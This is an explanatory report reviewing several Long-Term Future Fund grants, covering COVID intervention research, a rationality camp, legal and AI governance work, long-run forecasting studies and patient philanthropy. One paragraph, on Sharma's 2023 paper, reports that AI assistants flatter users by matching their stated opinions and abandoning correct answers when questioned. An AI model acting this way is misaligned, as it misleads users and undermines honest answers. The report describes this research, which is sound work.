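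The researchers wanted to know how much each of 17 restrictions had reduced the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below 1. Governments often introduced several restrictions at once, so the researchers needed places that had combined them differently to separate their effects. They spent 950 hours collecting the dates of restrictions in 114 regions across seven countries, and compared these with the numbers of cases and deaths. Their model also allowed transmission to drift from week to week for other reasons, such as people becoming more careful, because otherwise they might have attributed every change to the restrictions.

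In the model, the effects of different restrictions multiply. Closing businesses reduced the reproduction number by 35%, and banning all gatherings reduced it by 26%. Together they left 0.65 × 0.74, or about 48%, of the original number, a reduction of 52%. In a region where each infected person was infecting 1.7 others, this would bring the number down to about 0.8.

The most surprising result was that closing schools and universities reduced transmission by only 7% in the second wave, although studies of the first wave had consistently found it to be among the most effective measures. Sharma and colleagues thought this was mainly because testing, ventilation and smaller groups had made schools safer, so closing them helped less. All the restrictions together reduced transmission by 66%, compared with 77–82% in the first wave.

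This work was useful during a pandemic, and it makes the grant look good even without Bergal's argument about Sharma's career. But she was clear that the work was not why she had recommended the grant.

#### At Anthropic

Sharma did go into AI safety. He joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in August 2023 and came to lead its safeguards research team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He worked there on defences against people using AI to create biological threats, and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning*.

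He was the first author of a widely cited 2023 paper on sycophancy. He and his colleagues found that five AI assistants often adapted their answers to a user's stated opinion, or gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. Part of the cause seemed to be their training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.

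Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026 and published his resignation letter. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes his complaint that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to write and to study poetry. His post had about 1 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

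Bergal had bet that Sharma would use his skills in machine learning to make AI safer, and he did so at Anthropic for two and a half years. He probably did not need the fund's $9,798 to get there, since he already had a place at Oxford, a strong publication record and a serious interest in safety. At most, the grant gave him a good paper and some useful contacts a little sooner. But the grant was so small that even a slight effect on his career might have justified it.

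### The Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning ($32,660)

CaSPAR was a week-long summer camp on rationality and effective altruism for Cambridge students, mostly mathematicians. The organisers looked for talented students who wanted to do good, then kept in touch with them to offer advice and opportunities when they were choosing careers. Habryka expected the grant to lead eventually to more good researchers working on the long-term future.

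Habryka compared CaSPAR to SPARC and ESPR, two similar camps for younger students that other longtermist funders had supported. SPARC had impressed him because several very promising people named it as the key reason they had become involved in the community. These accounts are encouraging, but they come only from people for whom the camp worked. Such students might well have found the community another way, and Habryka had no comparison with similar students who did not attend.

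Habryka's main doubt about CaSPAR was that it was shorter than the other two camps and had far fewer participants. He thought the ideal number was around 30, enough for people to form many connections but few enough for them to trust each other. The organisers had taken 12 students in 2019 and planned to take 16 the next time. A group of 16 has 120 possible pairs, just over a quarter of the 435 in a group of 30. The November grant included some money to enlarge the 2021 camp by admitting graduate students.

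The Long-Term Future Fund had given CaSPAR $26,300 in January 2020 for a camp that summer, which the organisers postponed to 2021 because of the pandemic. Most of the November money was for the camp after that, in 2022, so Habryka committed to a second camp before the first one he had funded took place. He admitted that he had little new evidence beyond some additional positive references. If he had waited a year, he would have had the results of the 2021 camp with several months left before the next one, but the organisers would have had less certainty when planning.

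The fund's next payout report, in spring 2021, was published too early to show how either camp went. It lists no further money for CaSPAR but includes $15,000 for SPARC.

### Nick Hollman ($24,000)

Hollman wanted to work with an organisation that advised India's Supreme Court. He would study the long-term challenges of using AI in the courts and eventually advise on them. This work was an early project of the Legal Priorities Project, a new organisation for legal research on the world's most pressing problems. It saw protecting future generations as the most important of these.

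Toner liked that Hollman would work alongside practitioners. People who advise a court can quickly tell a researcher which ideas are useless to them, whereas an academic may not find out for years. She called the grant an experiment and an investment in learning what kinds of work the Legal Priorities Project could support.

In the next round, the fund gave the organisation itself $135,000 to hire two researchers and someone to run its operations. Daniel Eth, the guest manager who wrote up that grant, described the organisation's research agenda as its main output so far. He did not mention Hollman's project or anything the fund had learned from it. The agenda impressed him, and so did the team's academic credentials, which might persuade legal scholars and policymakers to take unfamiliar ideas seriously.

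The new researchers planned to study research that could be misused, such as some work in biology, and the protection of future generations through constitutional law. This was more academic than Hollman's project, and Eth had some doubts about it. Eth suspected that principled academic arguments rarely lead governments to adopt a policy, even when politicians cite them. Toner preferred working directly with a court's advisers, which was one answer to this problem. Eth supported the larger grant anyway because the organisation was trying something new, so funders would learn something about the whole area even if it failed.

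The Legal Priorities Project later became the Institute for Law & AI and narrowed its focus to the law and governance of AI. Hollman's subject was closer to that later focus than the work the fund paid for in 2021 was, although he was studying how courts use AI, and the institute works mainly on how the law should control it.

### Sam Clarke ($4,455)

Clarke needed money to move from New Zealand to Cambridge, England, where he had a job as a research assistant to Jess Whittlestone at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The fund normally avoids paying costs that an employer should cover, because employers might then stop paying them. But Toner thought an exception was reasonable because Cambridge apparently covered moving expenses only for contracts of more than two years, and Clarke's was for one year.

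The project was about "mid-term AI impacts". In 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone published a survey of research on how AI might affect society in the long term, covering science, cooperation, power, values, and how people form beliefs. They also suggested questions to study next. AI might help countries cooperate, for example, or it might concentrate power in a few hands, and they thought it was far from clear whether the overall effect would be good.

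Clarke also worked with Alexis Carlier on a survey of AI safety and governance researchers about which AI catastrophe scenarios they found most likely. The fund had given Carlier $5,000 for the survey in September 2020, and Bergal, who took it, thought it was good.

Clarke's grant has the clearest link between the money and a result of these five. He took up the post, and he and Whittlestone published work on the subject he had moved to study. Whittlestone might have hired someone who already lived in Cambridge, or Clarke might have paid for the flight himself, but $4,455 is not much to spend to make sure the work happened. In the next round, the fund paid $6,917 for a research assistant on another project, by Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, on the lessons from COVID-19 for preventing worse catastrophes.

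## What did the grants on forecasting and long-run philanthropy find?

The other three grants, worth up to $99,916, paid for research on two practical questions for anyone who wants to improve the distant future. The first is whether people can predict the effects of their actions many years ahead. The second is whether to give money away now or invest it and give later.

### David Bernard (up to $55,000)

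Bernard, a PhD student at the Paris School of Economics, began his application with a common objection to longtermism. The objection is that even if the future could contain enormous value, nobody can predict how today's actions will affect it, so in practice people should choose between actions by their short-run effects. Economists and philosophers had some theory about this but very little evidence.

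Bernard saw two gaps in the best-known research on forecasting, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Accuracy in Tetlock's studies fell quickly over three to five years, but longtermists care about much longer periods. Tetlock's forecasters also predicted states of the world rather than the impact of actions.

#### States and impacts

A state forecast is a prediction of what the world will be like, while an impact forecast is a prediction of the difference an action will make. Suppose a charity gives cash to a village, and a forecaster predicts that the average income there in ten years will be $1,000. If it turns out to be $1,030, the forecast was only 3% too low. But if the income would have been $1,010 without the cash, the impact was $20, which is less than the forecaster's $30 error. Someone can therefore be good at predicting incomes and still have little idea whether the cash helped.

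Bernard proposed to collect forecasts of the results of randomised controlled trials over 1 to 20 years and see how the forecasts' accuracy changed with the time horizon. Researchers can't observe the same people both with and without a treatment, so in these trials they assign people to a treatment or a control group by chance. The difference between the groups then gives an estimate of the impact.

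Habryka thought Tetlock's research had influenced important decisions among longtermists, although it was very unclear what it implied for forecasts more than five years ahead. He did not know whether trials were the best way to study this, and could imagine Bernard not finding much. But he thought the question was important, and Bernard had good references from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and had impressed him with a talk and a paper on related topics.

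#### Who forecasts well

Bernard described the final design in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a request for extra money on Manifund, a site where backers buy shares in projects. For each of seven trials, participants could see the early results, typically from about two years in, and had to predict the results after 5 to 10 years. The trials were already well under way, so Bernard could check an eight-year forecast within months.

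The Long-Term Future Fund had paid for other parts of the project, and the $3,000 from Manifund was to pay forecasters with excellent track records. Bernard wanted to recruit 30 and thought he had a 75% chance of doing so. He offered $50 an hour, which was too little for many, and spent only $1,100. He admitted he had been significantly overconfident.

He released the study as a preprint, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), with 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people. The forecasters also beat the academics on Bernard's preferred measure, the log score, which depends on how much probability a person gave to what happened. There was no significant difference between the two groups when he counted only the distance between each person's best guess and the result.

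The two measures can disagree because the log score also depends on how confident a forecaster was. If two people both predict an effect of 10 and the true effect is 15, their best guesses are equally wrong. But if one was almost certain that the effect lay between 9 and 11, and the other thought anything from 0 to 20 was plausible, the first gets a far worse log score. All the groups in the study were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so.

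This comparison is the project's most original result, and it depended on a small sum from Manifund as well as the fund's money. Less encouragingly, neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. Bernard also gave randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the local setting, and found no evidence that any of it helped.

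A larger analysis, *Forecasting Social Science*, found somewhat more encouraging results. It covers all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where Bernard had recruited his academics. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted the real effect quite well. The analysis includes every kind of project on the platform, so it is weaker evidence about long-run effects.

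#### Does accuracy fall with time?

Bernard also studied this question in a post for Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that had hired him, using statistical forecasts from the surrogate index method. This method predicts a trial's long-run effect from its early results. Researchers first use separate data that follows other people for years to learn how early outcomes, such as health or schooling, predict later ones, such as income. They then predict the later outcomes of everyone in the trial. The forecast is the difference between the predicted outcomes of the treatment and control groups. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the method on nine development trials and found that it tended to underestimate the long-run effects.

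For the post, Bernard used eight trials with horizons of 1 to 20 years, including trials of cash transfers in Mexico and deworming in Kenya. Long-range questions may be easier or harder than short-range ones, so he compared forecasts of the same result made at different horizons. For example, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data, which is an eight-year forecast, and again from six years of data, which is a four-year forecast.

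The squared error rose by 0.0009 a year, or 0.018 over 20 years, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. This increase is very small and was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so accuracy may not have fallen at all, or it may have fallen three times as fast as estimated.

Bernard then asked how much a rational person should trust forecasts about the much more distant future. His model starts from the belief that an action probably has no effect, and moves towards the forecast by an amount that depends on how noisy the forecast is. He took the variance of the real long-run effects in the trials, 0.054, as a measure of how much effects vary. The weight on a forecast *t* years ahead is then 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009*t*). That is 75% at 20 years and 50% at 60 years. It reaches 10% after 561 years, by Bernard's more exact calculation.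 (The introduction to his post gives 1,600 years, which does not fit these inputs.)

Even after this discount, a forecast benefit 561 years away that is a thousand times larger than one today counts for a hundred times as much, which could reassure a longtermist. Bernard got the 561-year figure by extending a trend from 20 years of data over centuries, which he called a "heroic assumption". The weight on a forecast fell to 10% after 68 years when he let the errors grow faster over time, and after 13,276 years when he let them grow slower. The model also assumes that real effects vary as much in the distant future as they do now. If their variation grows as fast as the noise, the weight on the forecast does not fall at all.

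The trials may be unusual, because researchers are more likely to follow up a programme for decades if they expect its effects to last. Evidence about cash and deworming also may not apply to attempts to prevent a catastrophe. Bernard's work is useful for horizons of up to 20 years, but it largely doesn't answer the objection he started from.

Bernard had presented a related project on statistical forecasts in 2019, so the grant deserves more credit for the study of human forecasters than for the statistical work. That study became a chapter of the thesis he defended in September 2023. He now works at Coefficient Giving on building the field of global catastrophe prevention.

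### Maximilian Negele ($3,579)

Patient philanthropy means investing money now in order to give more later. Founders Pledge (2020), a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, considered setting up a fund that would invest members' contributions by default, potentially for centuries or millennia, and make a grant only when there was a strong case that giving was better than investing. The idea came largely from the work of Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute.

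Long-run philanthropy is attractive because of compound interest. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century. But the money does no good if the foundation collapses, a government seizes its assets or later trustees spend them on something else. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, the foundation has a 37% chance of avoiding one for the whole century, and the expected sum is still about $48 million. If the chance is 5% a year, the expected sum is about $780,000, less than the donor started with.

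The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how long institutions last. Negele was to work with Trammell on the historical record of universities, philanthropic foundations and Catholic orders. Wage thought Trammell's research was promising and pointed out that it relied on assumptions about moving wealth into the future.

Such a study is difficult because failed institutions are hard to find. Oxford and the Benedictines are well known, but to estimate the yearly risk of failure, a researcher also has to count the universities and orders that disappeared. The researcher then has to decide whether an institution has survived if it kept its name and money but changed its purpose.

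Negele does not appear to have published any findings, and later worked at the Boston Consulting Group before joining cFactual, a consultancy for organisations that aim to do a lot of good. Others have taken an interest in the same question, including Jehn, who wrote on the EA Forum about an article by Frederic Hanusch and Frank Biermann on what very long-lived organisations have in common.

### Nuño Sempere ($41,337)

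Sempere received money for a year of independent research, working with Trammell on the timing of philanthropy and with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on forecasting. The Long-Term Future Fund was most optimistic about the work on timing, which Sempere had begun as a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Trammell, his mentor there, gave him a positive reference.

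#### Money and people

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) examines how a social movement such as effective altruism should use its money and its members' time. The movement can invest its money or spend it on recruitment or direct work, such as delivering malaria nets. Its members can do direct work, recruit others, or earn to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. In one version of the model, the movement can also hire outsiders.

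In the model, much depends on whether the movement is "patient", meaning that δ < *r* − γη. Here δ is the rate at which the movement discounts the future, including the yearly risk of losing its money or its values. The return on investments is *r*, γ is the growth rate of worker productivity, and η measures how quickly extra direct work becomes less valuable. Suppose investments return 5% and productivity grows by 1.5%. If η is 1, the threshold for δ is 3.5%, so a movement with a discount rate of 3% is patient. If η is 2, the threshold falls to 2% and the same movement is impatient. Negele's research could have helped estimate part of δ.

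In a patient movement, money keeps growing but the number of members levels off, because members leave at a steady rate and recruiting gets harder however much the movement spends on it. If 5% leave each year and the movement can never attract more than 500 new people a year, it stops growing at 10,000 members. People become scarce compared with money, so the movement should eventually stop asking its members to earn more money. In the long run, nearly all its spending goes either to recruitment or to direct work, depending on where money is the better substitute for people.

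After a reader questioned the limit on membership, the authors explained that it is an assumption about recruitment. If spending more money could always bring in more recruits, the movement could grow forever. But that would make recruitment more attractive, and it would not restore the case for earning to give.

This work changed Trammell's mind. In a March 2020 podcast, he had argued that earning to give was still highly valuable because the balance between money and people fluctuates and money would become scarce again. The model suggested that this argument was wrong, since money should keep growing relative to people in the long run.

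The advice is hard to apply at any particular moment because the paper leaves open whether effective altruism had already reached the point where earning to give should decline. The paper also treats all members as alike, although some could earn far more than others, and leaves out research and efforts to reduce existential risk. One reader objected that the movement can lose donors as well as workers. The reply was that this would lower the effective return on money and make the movement less likely to count as patient, but would not otherwise change the conclusions. The objection has looked more serious since the movement lost FTX's money in 2022.

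Sempere's draft of *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020) was already at least 55 pages long by 24 September, two months before the fund announced the round, so it is hard to say how much of the model the grant paid for. The grant probably helped him finish the work.

#### Checking the fund's earlier grants

Sempere and Gooen built Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many prediction sites. Gooen suggested that Sempere look into how the fund's earlier grants had turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) evaluates 23 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, whose recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund, which reviewed its grants only informally, nor a large donor had already done this.

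| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%, which disappointed him a little, though he thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. His own counts are slightly better. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If all six grants with very little information also succeeded, the share would be 74%.

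Sempere quickly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient, mostly without contacting anyone, and judged the results himself. When he followed up on some people who had little online, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Negele may also have produced such work.

Sempere kept most of the individual evaluations private, partly because a mistaken one could hurt the person evaluated, but he published two as examples. Robert Miles had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. The nine videos he had made since the grant averaged 107,000 views, compared with about 20,000 for his earlier ones. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, though he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow had received $50,000, and its organiser said the money kept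 it open until it could support itself. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected.

The categories also leave out how much good each grant did. A fund with one enormous success and many failures could do better than one whose grants all met modest expectations. Sempere noticed, however, that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better, a pattern that could help with future decisions.

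Sempere was living on a grant from the fund when he published the evaluation, which gave him a reason to judge it favorably. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. His results also do not apply directly to the November 2020 round because, as readers pointed out, the fund had changed a good deal since 2018.
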